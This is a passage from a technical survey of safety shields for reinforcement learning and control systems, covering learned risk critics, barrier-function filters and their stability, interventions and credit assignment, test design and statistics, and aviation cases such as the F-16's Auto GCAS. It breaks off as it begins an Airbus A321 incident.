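where b(s′) is the backup policy's action and Q is zero at the end of the horizon. This recursion has no discount, so a certain violation scores 1 at any distance within the horizon. Accelerating at 4 metres scores 1 if H is at least 3 and 0 if H is 2. The proof therefore assumes that H is long enough to reveal every action that is too risky.

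If the risk estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the allowed risks again add up to a bound for the whole run. For the counting mode, the paper calculates how much data the estimates need. For the car's grid of 287 states and three actions, its formula requires about 400 million visits to every state–action pair, including pairs that lead to a crash, assuming a horizon of 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence. The formula allows for any state to follow any other, so the real requirement is probably far lower, but the proof doesn't cover smaller data sets.

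A small Pac-Man game with a safety target of 99 percent shows what the missing model costs.

| Mode | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated from counts | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| No model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

The counting mode came close to the target by giving up nearly all the reward, while the mode without a model kept the reward but missed the target by a wide margin. Each of the two learning modes met the target on average in five of nine tasks. Some shortfalls were within the margin of error, but the paper's claim that safety rates match the theory "in almost all cases" is too strong.

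Goodall and Belardinelli also handle limits that depend on past events by adding a small automaton's state to the system's state. In the video game Seaquest, for instance, a submarine had to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield used a learned neural model of the game to simulate 512 possible futures at each step. Compared with an agent without safety measures, the shield reduced the violation rate by 86 percent, and the reward was about the same.

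This improvement was measured, but it isn't guaranteed. The shield allowed a risk of 1 percent at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps. Over an episode of that length, the risks add up to 270, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability because no probability exceeds 1.

### Predicting a fall

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains its critic without a recursion. It labels each recorded state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the robot fell within the next H steps. Five networks learn to predict the label, and the shield uses an average that gives weight only to the most pessimistic predictions. Instead of switching to a recovery policy, it then adjusts the proposed action u₀:

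u = u₀ + max(0, c − aᵀu₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ) · a.

Here a is the direction in which changing the action most improves predicted safety, c is the level that aᵀu should reach, σ is the disagreement among the networks, and λ is 1,000. The formula is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the correction when the controller is trained.

More disagreement makes the correction smaller for the same predicted shortfall. The effect is small when the action strongly affects predicted safety. But if ‖a‖ is 0.01 and σ is 0.3, the shield makes only about half the correction it would make without disagreement. The pessimistic average makes the correction larger, so it is unclear which effect is larger in an unfamiliar state. By contrast, the Gaussian-process shield always becomes stricter as its uncertainty grows.

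A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise in the tests, although the paper's list of settings gives 5. With 50 steps, the labels were harder to learn and the shield became too cautious. With the shield, the robot fell less often under random pushes than with an ordinary learned controller or one with a learned barrier function.

The paper also compares the critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, the new critic warned of a fall 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. It missed 8 percent of failures, compared with SafeFall's 17 percent, but raised false alarms in 7 percent of safe cases, compared with 2 percent. The paper reports an accuracy of about 62 percent for both predictors, which does not fit these error rates, so the gain in warning time is the more reliable finding. All the tests were in simulation, and the method has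 no proven bound on the risk of a fall.

The labels have the same weakness as the critic in Recovery RL. They record whether the robot fell while using the controller it had at the time, and a better controller might have prevented the fall.

### One critic per limit or one for all

With several limits, a designer can train a separate critic for each limit or a single critic for the risk of violating any of them. Separate critics miss conflicts between limits if each estimates risk under a different recovery policy.

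Suppose a machine room must stay at or below 30 °C while it runs on a battery for six minutes. The room is now at 28 °C, and the battery has 2 units of charge above a reserve that must not be used. Running the fan for a minute cools the room by 1 °C and uses 1 unit, while leaving it off for a minute warms the room by 1 °C. The controller proposes to keep the fan off for the first minute and run a computing job that uses 1 unit.

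After that minute, the room is at 29 °C, the battery has 1 unit left, and five minutes remain. Both critics give a risk of 0, the temperature critic on the assumption that the fan will stay on and the battery critic on the assumption that it will stay off. But keeping the temperature within its limit takes at least two minutes of cooling, and the battery can supply only one, so no recovery policy keeps both limits.

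| First action | Temperature critic | Battery critic | Worse of the two | Joint critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the fan off without the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second action is safe because 2 units remain, enough for the two minutes of cooling that the room needs. The separate critics cannot distinguish the two actions, even if we take the worse of their scores. A joint critic can distinguish them if it predicts far enough ahead. The violation may come as late as the fifth minute, so a critic with the settings in the first row of the earlier table would not detect it.

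Using a separate critic for each limit is sound if all the critics estimate risk under the same recovery policy. If their scores are undiscounted probabilities, the chance of breaking at least one limit is then between the largest score and the sum of the scores. For example, if an action has a 4 percent risk of breaking one limit and a 3 percent risk of breaking another, the chance that it breaks at least one is between 4 and 7 percent. A threshold of 5 percent on each critic would accept this action even though that chance may exceed 5 percent, so the shield should apply the threshold to the sum.

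None of the four papers compares separate critics with a joint one. The three that learn a critic combine all violations into a single event, and the Gaussian-process shield checks every limit along one backup trajectory. A reasonable design is to train one recovery policy to avoid violating any limit and use a joint critic to decide when to intervene. Separate critics for that policy can then show which limit is at risk. They also help when one limit is violated much more often than another, because the frequent violations can dominate the joint critic's training data.

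### Rare states and violations during training

A neural network estimates risk even for states unlike any in its training data, and those estimates may be badly wrong. A recovery policy makes such errors more harmful because it looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose ten actions each carry a 20 percent risk, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 12 percent on average. Recovery RL counters this by training two critics and using the higher estimate, but both can be wrong in the same way if neither was trained on relevant data.

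A successful shield also makes dangerous states rarer in new data, so the critic may gradually lose its ability to identify them. To prevent this, the receding-horizon method keeps unsafe examples in a separate store and draws 80 percent of each training batch from it, but this distorts the probabilities. If only 1 percent of states in operation are unsafe, a state with a true risk of 1 percent would score about 80 percent after this training, assuming no other weighting. Designers should therefore recalibrate the scores on data with realistic proportions of safe and unsafe states before treating them as probabilities.

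Learning from violations also requires allowing some to happen. Recovery RL confines many of them to a supervised stage before training, but its critic still makes mistakes afterwards. RECREG can avoid an unsafe learning period only in the mode that is given the transition probabilities in advance. The Gaussian-process shield needs no examples of violations, because the designer states the limits and the shield learns only how the system moves. It can still break limits early on if its uncertainty estimates are too small. A designer can reduce that risk by allowing only small departures from the backup controller until the predictions prove accurate on new data.

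## How a shield changes the behaviour of the controller behind it

A shield can enforce every limit and still stop the system from completing its task. Engineers design a nominal controller to make the system settle where they want it, assuming that its actions reach the actuators unchanged. When a shield replaces some of those actions, the system behaves differently, and a proof that the limits hold does not show that the system will still settle there.

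### A different system for each set of binding limits

*Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) studies shields that enforce a barrier condition for each limit through a quadratic program. As long as the same limits bind, the corrected action is a linear function of the state plus a constant, so the system and the shield together form a linear system. Each set of binding limits gives a different linear system, called a mode. A stable nominal controller guarantees stability only in the mode where no limit binds.

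When a barrier condition is binding, it holds with equality, so the limit's margin h changes at the rate −αh, where α is the gain. When the system is at rest, the margin is constant and must therefore be zero, so any resting point that the shield adds lies on the boundary of the allowed states. When the system is moving, the margin shrinks towards zero, so an instability can carry the system along the boundary but not across it.

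One of the paper's examples has two variables and one input:

ẋ₁ = 2x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = x₁ + u, with −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

On its own, the controller u = −4x₁ + x₂ brings both variables to zero. Suppose the system is at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The controller outputs u = −5, which would push x₂ below its limit of −1. To hold x₂ at the limit, the shield must set u = −x₁, which cancels only half of x₁'s own growth. That leaves ẋ₁ = x₁, so x₁ grows as e^t, reaching 2.7 after one unit of time, 20 after three and 148 after five. Meanwhile x₂ stays at its limit and the shield logs no violation. Without the shield, x₂ would have fallen to about −2.8 before both variables settled at zero.

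The shield also adds a resting point at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, where the shield replaces the controller's proposed −1 with 0. A small push from there towards positive x₁ restarts the runaway.

A better choice of action at that moment would not have helped, because the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at a rate of x₁ whatever the input. Once this difference exceeds 1, it must keep growing while x₂ stays within its limits, and here it starts at 2. If the designer had also limited x₁, even to a value as loose as 100, the starting state would have been a dead end, and a joint computation of the viable set would have excluded it. Designers easily leave out such a limit because the nominal controller normally keeps the variable under control. The most direct remedy for drift is to limit the drifting variable as well.

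### The minimum-phase test

A designer can look for this problem in advance by asking what the rest of the system does while the shield holds the limited variables exactly at their limits. If the rest settles on its own, control engineers call the system minimum phase. For a linear system, the test goes as follows:

1. List the sets of limits that can bind together.
2. For each set, work out the corrected action and insert it into the system's equations.
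3. Compute the eigenvalues, which give the rates of growth or decay. At least one per binding limit equals −α. The mode is stable if all the others have negative real parts.

In the example, the eigenvalues are −1 and +1, so the test fails. Changing the gain changes only the first eigenvalue. Retuning the controller does not help either, because holding x₂ already determines the only input. If there are more inputs than binding limits, the nominal controller still influences the remaining motion, and a different controller may stabilise the mode.

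An unstable mode does not always cause a runaway. In another of the paper's examples, a mode also has an eigenvalue of +1, but the system leaves that mode within one unit of time, and the plotted trajectories all converge to zero. A runaway is certain from some starting states if the mode's resting point lies in the region where the mode applies and that region extends infinitely in a direction of growth. The designer can rule out a runaway by finding a single quadratic function of the state that decreases in every mode, but failing to find one does not prove that a runaway can occur.

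Mousavi and colleagues assume that the quadratic program always has a solution and that the action affects each limited quantity's first derivative. They also leave out the actuator range.

*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear systems and higher derivatives, though for one barrier at a time. Its condition is milder than the classical test because a shield only has to keep the margin nonnegative, not at zero. The condition is met if moving the limited variable away from its limit can stabilise the rest of the system. The example fails this condition too, because raising x₂ from −1 makes the difference x₁ − x₂ grow faster. The paper recommends checking the condition before using a barrier function as a filter.

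### Sticking, chattering and loops

A robot whose controller always drives straight towards its goal can get stuck if the goal is on the other side of a long wall. The shield removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There, the proposed velocity points straight into the wall, so the shield removes all of it and the robot stops. In the log, this appears as a constant intervention with the same limit binding and no movement. The robot needs a controller that can plan a route around the wall, because adjusting the shield will not get it past. If the goal lies outside the limits, stopping at the boundary is correct and the operator should change the goal.

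Chattering is a rapid alternation between the controller's actions and the shield's corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that it can threaten safety. Engineers may not have tested the shield's model against such fast input changes, so the model's error bounds may no longer hold.

A re-entry margin reduces chattering in shields that switch to a backup controller. The shield returns control only when the system is further inside the limits than it was at the handover. The margin has to be larger than the change that noise or a single sampling step can cause, or the switching will continue. Latched switching has a similar effect. If the car's backup keeps control from 4 metres until the car has stopped, the controller regains control once before the wall instead of twice, and the car still arrives in eight steps.

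The shield can also mix the two controllers gradually. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013), the safety controller's share rises as the system nears the switching surface, so the system approaches the surface without crossing it. With abrupt switching, a changing disturbance can make the shield chatter between the controllers as fast as the disturbance changes.

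An ordinary predictive filter minimises only the current correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead simulate the nominal controller for M steps and minimise a weighted sum of the squared corrections predicted over those steps. The constraints stay the same, so the filter remains recursively feasible. On a small real drone, looking ahead ten steps reduced the oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

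They reject the more common remedy of penalising changes in the input because it also alters safe actions far from any limit. Their own filter also overrides some safe actions, but only when it expects to intervene soon. For example, if the car is at 2.25 metres and moving at 3 m/s, with a controller that always proposes +2 m/s² and six-step plans that must end at a standstill, the ordinary filter accepts the proposal and later has to brake fully for four steps. A filter that weights all six corrections equally brakes at 1 m/s² immediately and plans to stop at 6.75 metres. This reduces the largest correction from 4 to 3 m/s², but the car slows down earlier than it needs to.

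Loops are slower than chattering and harder to fix by changing the shield. The shield moves the system away from a limit, the unchanged controller brings it back, and the shield intervenes again. Handing over to a recovery policy, as Recovery RL does, can produce the same pattern. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) show an extreme case in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*. In one task, a simulated robot had to pick up an onion without disturbing nearby bottles. The onion lay so close to the bottles that a barrier-based shield kept pulling the gripper away until time ran out. Success fell from 81.3 percent without the shield to 1.3 percent with it. The shield also had little harm to prevent. Without it, the penalty for the controller's contacts was only 0.067, compared with tens of points in many of the other tasks. The geometric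 margin was probably too strict for this task, but where the margin is right, the controller has to change to end the loop.

### Which action gets the credit

When a controller learns behind a shield, the learning algorithm has to assign the reward to an action. Suppose the controller proposes +2 at 4 metres and 4 m/s, and the shield executes 0 instead. The algorithm can store either +2 or 0 with the resulting reward and next state.

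Storing the executed action gives the learner a correct record of what happened to the car. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another controller chose, but on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization expect actions from their own current policy. The learner also gets no direct evidence about the action it proposed, so it may keep proposing that action.

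Storing the proposed action fits on-policy learning, but every proposal between 0 and +2 then leads to the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The learner gets no signal favouring 0 over +2, so its proposals can drift far into the forbidden range.

Some designers make the projection the last layer of the policy network, so that training gradients pass through it. Aliasing then removes part of the gradient, and removes more of it as more limits bind. In the example with two pumps, every proposal close to (2, 2) becomes (1, 1), so small changes to the proposal don't affect the executed action and the gradient is zero. Markgraf and colleagues find that aliasing does more harm in this design than when the learner treats the shield as part of the environment. With suitable extra terms in the training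 objective, however, the built-in projection can match or beat the other design.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which makes +2 worse than +1 and +1 worse than 0. Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated drone and averaged the results over five learning algorithms with ten random starts each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both for shields that replace actions and for those that project them. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, improved results for shields that project actions but worsened them for shields that replace actions.

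A fixed penalty per intervention is hard to tune. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a penalty of 0.01 did not affect how often a simulated robot triggered its shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance fell sharply.

One proposed method checks each action for its whole duration before it starts and corrects it if an emergency stop might become necessary. In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, this reduced emergency interventions from 2.5 to about 0.25 percent of steps, with little or no loss of reward. The early correction is itself an intervention, so the robot stopped abruptly less often, but its controller did not necessarily learn to propose better actions.

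Algorithms that estimate the value of each action need one more precaution. They update the value of an action using the best value available in the next state, and with masking this maximum should cover only the allowed actions:

target = r + γ · max over allowed a′ of Q(s′, a′).

For example, if the car coasts from 4 metres at 4 m/s, the shield allows only full braking in the next state. Suppose the learner's estimated value there is 3 for braking and 10 for accelerating, which it has never tried. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct target is 3.7, but a formula that includes accelerating gives 10. Experience would never correct this error, because the shield never allows acceleration in that state. The hypersonic flight controller described earlier avoids the problem by restricting its updates to allowed actions. A learner that stores proposed actions does not need this restriction,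 because its value for "accelerate" already reflects what the shield does in response.

### Relying on the shield

If a shield prevents every collision during training, the controller never learns the consequences of one. It can drive straight at obstacles and rely on the shield to steer it away. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CBF-RL* on a simulated robot that had to cross a plane with obstacles. They trained one controller with a barrier filter, one with a penalty, one with both and one with neither. One part of the penalty grows with how much the proposed velocity violates the barrier condition, and the other grows with the size of the correction, up to a fixed maximum. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

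| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the first two controllers looked equally good. Without it, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with no safety measures. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how much a controller depends on its shield by measuring its success rate with the shield on.

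The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Training with the filter as well as the penalty raised the controller's success rate without the filter by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The gain was 4.1 points when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The filter had clearer benefits during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. Even the best controller failed in 7.3 percent of environments without the filter, compared with 1 percent with it.

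Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter, partly because noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use on the real robot. They used one barrier for the distance to the nearest obstacle and another for the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair. The real robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk towards them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a controller trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The paper gives no failure rate for the real robot, so these demonstrations do not show that removing the filter is safe.

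### Recording corrections without executing them

The failure-bank method of Cui and colleagues avoids reliance by keeping the shield's corrections out of the robot's actions altogether. They apply it to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method has four stages:

1. The model controls a simulated robot while a barrier-based module calculates how it would correct each action. The robot always executes the model's own action.
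2. A filter discards invalid records and weights the remaining corrections by what happened next. It also keeps successful actions that needed no correction, so that the model does not forget what already works.
3. The selected records join those from earlier rounds in a "failure bank".
4. Training fits a small set of additional weights to the bank. The new version replaces the old one only if its prediction error on separate data and its departure from the original model stay within set limits.

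Executing the shield's corrections would have distorted the data. In 46 paired episodes, the corrections prevented five failures but caused eight new ones. The shield had therefore caused eight of the nine failures that occurred with its corrections, and a model trained on those nine would have learned mostly from failures the shield introduced.

The data came from a single task, and two models were tested on ten tasks. The contact cost in the table excludes any cost already present at the start of an episode.

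| Model and method | Success | Contact cost |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 66.0% | 47.76 |
| π0.5 with a runtime shield | 49.1% | 29.01 |
| π0.5 after failure-bank training | 74.5% | 30.76 |
| π0, original | 47.5% | 10.62 |
| π0 with a runtime shield | 44.9% | 6.27 |
| π0 after failure-bank training | 54.4% | 8.09 |

Failure-bank training kept most of the shield's reduction in cost and raised success instead of lowering it. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its corrections came from the simulator's exact geometry, while the runtime shield estimated the geometry from images. More rounds did not always help. On one task, success peaked after the second round, cost was lowest after the third, and both then fluctuated.

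The method also has to let the model make harmful contacts while it collects data, which is acceptable in a simulator but rarely on a real machine. The trained models still touched objects they should have avoided, so a designer would still need a shield during operation for any limit that must hold at every step. The training would make the shield intervene less often.

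## Testing a shield and judging whether it is ready

A controller that rarely needs its shield also rarely tests it. If the trained controller always brakes early, ordinary runs cannot reveal whether the shield would have stopped the car. A reviewer has to create the difficult cases deliberately, in roughly this order:

1. Start runs near the edge of the viable set and near the corners where limits meet.
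2. Replace the trained controller with the worst one available.
3. Vary the model, the delays, the sensor readings and the strength of the actuators, one at a time and then together.
4. Continue each run past the longest recovery time.
5. Time the shield's computation in its hardest cases, on the computer that will run it.

### Making the test hard enough

At 4 metres, the edge of the car's viable set is at 4.9 m/s. When no formula gives the edge, the reviewer can search for it by simulating the backup controller. From 4 metres, full braking fails at 5 m/s and succeeds at 4.5, 4.75 and 4.875, so the edge lies between 4.875 and 5. Tests that begin just inside the edge check whether the shield stays within the limits when that is still possible, while those that begin just outside check whether it at least does the least harmful thing.

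Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a corner test on a modified F-16. Their shield limited the altitude, the area in which the aircraft could fly, and the load factor, which is the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity. It mixed the pilot's command u₀ with the command of a backup turn, u_b:

u = (1 − λ)u₀ + λu_b, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h ≥ 0 is the smallest margin the shield predicts along the backup turn, and a larger β makes the backup take over later. In one test, the pilot flew toward the edge of the permitted area with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would reach the edge and the altitude floor at about the same time. The shield banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and pulled up, and the aircraft stayed within both limits.

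The pilots also tried to push past the limits, which they would rarely do in normal flying. For the car, the worst controller always outputs +2. With several limits, there may be no single worst controller. The reviewer then needs a separate controller to push towards each limit and each corner, and preferably another trained with a reward for breaking limits.

Good performance in normal operation is weak evidence that the shield's model is accurate. *Physical AI* warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A car that has only braked gently will follow its model closely even if full braking delivers 1.8 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² the model assumes. Sensor tests should include readings that are steady but wrong, because a shield that copes with random noise may still accept them.

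A short test run can end before a dead end has any visible effect. The car that must keep moving at 1 m/s or more is in a dead end from the start, but it can drive at that speed for 20 steps without breaking a limit, so it would pass a 20-step test and fail every 21-step test. The run has to last longer than the recovery manoeuvre and longer than it takes to use up any stored resource, such as the glider's 26 seconds of energy. Switching to the backup controller at the end of each run reveals dead ends entered in the last few steps.

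The reviewer should record the shield's slowest response time as well as its average, and count a late response as a missing one. The timing should cover the whole path from sensor to actuator because slow perception can also invalidate a safety guarantee, as *Physical AI* notes.

### What to record

For each run, the reviewer needs the violations of each limit, the steps at which the shield found no allowed action, the number and size of the interventions, the smallest remaining margin, and how well the system performed its task.

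The margin should include the room needed for recovery. For the car, this margin is 10 − p − v²/4, which was already negative at step 5 of the original example. If there is no such formula, the reviewer can simulate the backup controller from every logged state after the test, when computing time hardly matters. A negative result means that this backup could not have saved the system from that state, though another one might have.

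The table compares a one-step shield with one that uses the viable set. The gentle controller accelerates to 2 m/s, coasts to 8 metres and then brakes fully. The other controller always outputs +2.

| Measure | Gentle, one-step | Gentle, viable set | Always +2, one-step | Always +2, viable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps with no allowed action before a crash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
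| Corrections while an allowed action exists, until the car stops or crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest recovery margin | 1 m | 1 m | −8 m | 0 m |
| Outcome | Stops at 9 m | Stops at 9 m | Hits the wall | Stops at 10 m |

With the gentle controller, both shields produce the same log, and a thousand runs would show no violations with either. The violation count misses the dead ends that this controller happened to avoid, so it doesn't reveal that the one-step shield lets the car crash with the other controller.

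Counting interventions is not enough, because some of them are unnecessary. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives a useful standard: a filter should override an action only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. The braking-distance barrier with a gain of 1 fails this standard when it slows the car at 4 metres and 4 m/s, because coasting would still be safe there.

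How often a shield intervenes also depends on which states the test runs visit, so Kim and colleagues compare shields by the set of states in which each one does not intervene. This is a fairer way to choose between two shields, though an operator can't use it to predict how often the chosen one will intervene.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) measures the total correction over a run. Its filter uses a learned estimate of future corrections to choose among actions that the barrier condition already allows. A bad estimate can increase the total correction but can't make the actions unsafe, provided an allowed action always exists.

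Adding up the squared corrections can rank two shields differently from counting the corrections. In the earlier six-step example with two predictive filters, the ordinary filter corrects five of the car's actions, and the smoother filter's initial plan corrects all six. But the squared corrections add up to 68 for the ordinary filter and 54 for the smoother plan.

### How many runs are enough

If the true violation rate is p per run, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper 95 percent confidence bound:

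p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A thousand runs without a violation therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the violation rate. The table gives the number of runs needed for stricter targets, rounded up.

| Rate to rule out | No violation, 95% confidence | No violation, 99% confidence | One violation, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,610 | 4,750 |
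| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,100 | 47,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.61 million | 4.75 million |

At ten seconds each, 3 million runs on a real car would take almost a year. A simulator can do them much faster, but the bound then applies to the simulator.

The runs must be independent and resemble the intended use. A thousand steps of one run do not count as a thousand runs. If a violation leads the designer to change the shield, the count starts again with new runs, because the designer may have fitted the new version to the old runs. A bound for ten-second runs does not directly apply to an hour-long run.

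Starting test runs near the edge can reduce the number needed to show that a shield meets a strict target. Suppose the system gets near the edge in at most 1 of every 200 operating runs, and 1,000 test runs started there show no violation. Those test runs put the violation rate from near the edge at 0.3 percent or less. If the system cannot fail without first getting near the edge, the rate for all operation is at most 0.3 percent of 1 in 200, or about 1 in 67,000. Showing this with ordinary runs would take about 200,000 of them. This method works only if the starting states are at least as hard as those the system reaches in use, and if the figure of 1 in 200 is reliable.

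Singletary and colleagues completed all 14 test points in their flight tests, but so few successes prove little statistically. Even if these had been independent random trials, a failure rate of up to 19 percent would still be plausible. The tests are better evidence that the method can work on a real aircraft against a pilot who is trying to defeat it.

### A ground-collision shield in 64,493 simulated flights

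In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024) carried out most of this procedure on a shield for small aircraft. They built an autopilot that flew a simulated Cessna 172 towards the ground over southern California, with random speeds, bank angles and winds. When the shield predicted less than 50 feet of clearance, a second autopilot made the aircraft climb straight ahead or while turning left or right.

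The shield acted in 49,804 of the 64,493 flights, and 771 of those 49,804 ended in a collision, a protection rate of 98.45 percent. The rate should exclude the other flights because they provide little evidence of the shield's ability to recover an aircraft. Hook and colleagues also recorded the smallest height above the terrain in each flight and used it to link the failures to low speed and mountains.

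The average success rate of 98.45 percent hides a higher failure rate in left-hand climbs. They failed 3.38 percent of the time, compared with 1.21 percent for right-hand climbs, which made up 84 percent of the recoveries. The left-hand rate is almost three times as high, although the report calls the two comparable. A separate test of the flight-path predictor had already found larger errors in left turns, especially when the aircraft was heavy. Every flight in the main test carried one 180-pound pilot and 120 pounds of fuel, so the average does not cover heavier loads.

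They also excluded starts from which the shield would have acted at once, because they considered these unfair tests of it. This exclusion was too broad, since some of those aircraft could still have recovered. It would have been better to exclude only starts from which no manoeuvre could avoid the ground. They also left out the one flight in which the shield failed to act before a crash, because they judged that it had started too close to the terrain.

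To measure unnecessary interventions, Hook and colleagues replayed more than 8,000 real flights and checked when the shield would have taken over. It would have done so unnecessarily in 34.05 percent of them, mostly near airports. Such a replay is cheap and puts no one at risk. It also helps in interpreting the protection rate, because a shield can protect more aircraft simply by acting earlier. Most recoveries in the simulation cleared the terrain by more than the 50-foot buffer, so this shield may have acted earlier than it needed to.

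### From symptom to remedy

The F-16 tests revealed several faults that a reviewer can expect elsewhere. Singletary and colleagues report that the shield kept every limit, but the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The shield had clamped only the command, and its actuator model never overshoots. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The shield also acted earlier than necessary near the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the shield neither limited speed nor included it in its model.

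*Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a common reason shields intervene early. A shield that simulates only its backup controller may restrict a safe nominal controller to keep a poor backup usable. The paper proposes simulating the nominal controller too, so that the shield can avoid intervening when that controller's path is safe. Like any look-ahead, this simulation needs a long enough horizon or a terminal set.

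| Symptom | Method | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action passes, although no limit is broken yet | One-step mask or projection | An approved action led into a dead end | Require a viable next state or a complete backup plan |
| The program has no solution, although each limit alone allows an action | Barrier functions | The conditions are incompatible within the actuator range | Certify the limits together; lower the early gains |
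| A quantity overshoots while its command stays in range | Clamped commands | The actuator model is too simple | Tighten the clamp, or model the quantity as a state with fuller actuator dynamics |
| The system oscillates near a limit | Blending or switching | Control keeps passing back and forth | Strengthen the backup's share, or add a re-entry margin |
| The shield acts early although the controller's path is safe | Backup-based shield | The shield judges only a cautious backup | Simulate the nominal controller too; improve the backup |
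| An unlimited variable drifts while every limit holds | Barrier functions | Holding the limits leaves the rest of the system unstable | Limit that variable as well |
| No plan is found right after an approved action | Look-ahead shield | The terminal set is softened or inexact, or the solver is late | Keep the stored plan; correct the terminal constraint |
| Limits break while the recovery policy is in control | Learned critic | The warning comes too late, or the recovery is too weak | Lower the threshold, discount less, or train a better recovery |
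| Limits break without any intervention | Learned critic | The training data lack such states, or a sensor is wrong | Add data from those states; check the sensors independently |

### A shield in service on the F-16

The US Air Force has more than a decade of experience with Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved the student pilot in 2016. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, whereas a shield normally puts safety before staying close to the desired action.

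The order makes sense because users can turn the shield off and lose its protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements let the pilot do this. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided unnecessary interventions and recovered much as a pilot would.

To make "do not interfere" testable, the engineers looked for the last moment at which an alert pilot would act. A test pilot who helped develop the system told Aviation Today (2018) that this was 1.5 seconds. If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system can treat the situation as an emergency. Hobbs and colleagues also list requirements that the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, and that it must record every activation.

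Tests should also cover human intervention during a recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, quotes Mark Skoog on early trials in which pilots could always override the system. Overriding it for 0.3 seconds during a hard pull-up made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. A reviewer should therefore treat a mistaken override as another disturbance.

Before the system entered service, test pilots flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Shapiro. If the recoveries were independent and representative, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.18 percent per recovery. These were planned tests, so the failure rate in service could be higher.

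The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These pilots would probably have died without the system, so its benefit is hard to dispute.

The number of saves alone does not give a failure rate, which also requires the number of times the system should have acted but failed. A similar gap in the data had earlier delayed the programme for years. Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted it on the basis of accident data without denominators. The case for the system became clear after Pete Mapes, a physician and pilot, added flying hours as the denominator in a review that began in 2003.

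Hook and colleagues report that by 2021 the system had saved ten aircraft, and no aircraft equipped with it had flown into the ground under control. Ten successes without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, so the 1,670 test recoveries are the stronger statistical evidence.

The record also covers only one hazard. AFRL attributes about 24 percent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which this system does not prevent.

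### An Airbus that lost 4,000 feet

On 5 November 2014, a shield put an airliner in danger by acting on readings from two frozen sensors. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air-accident investigation agency, describes the flight of an Airbus A321 that was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board.

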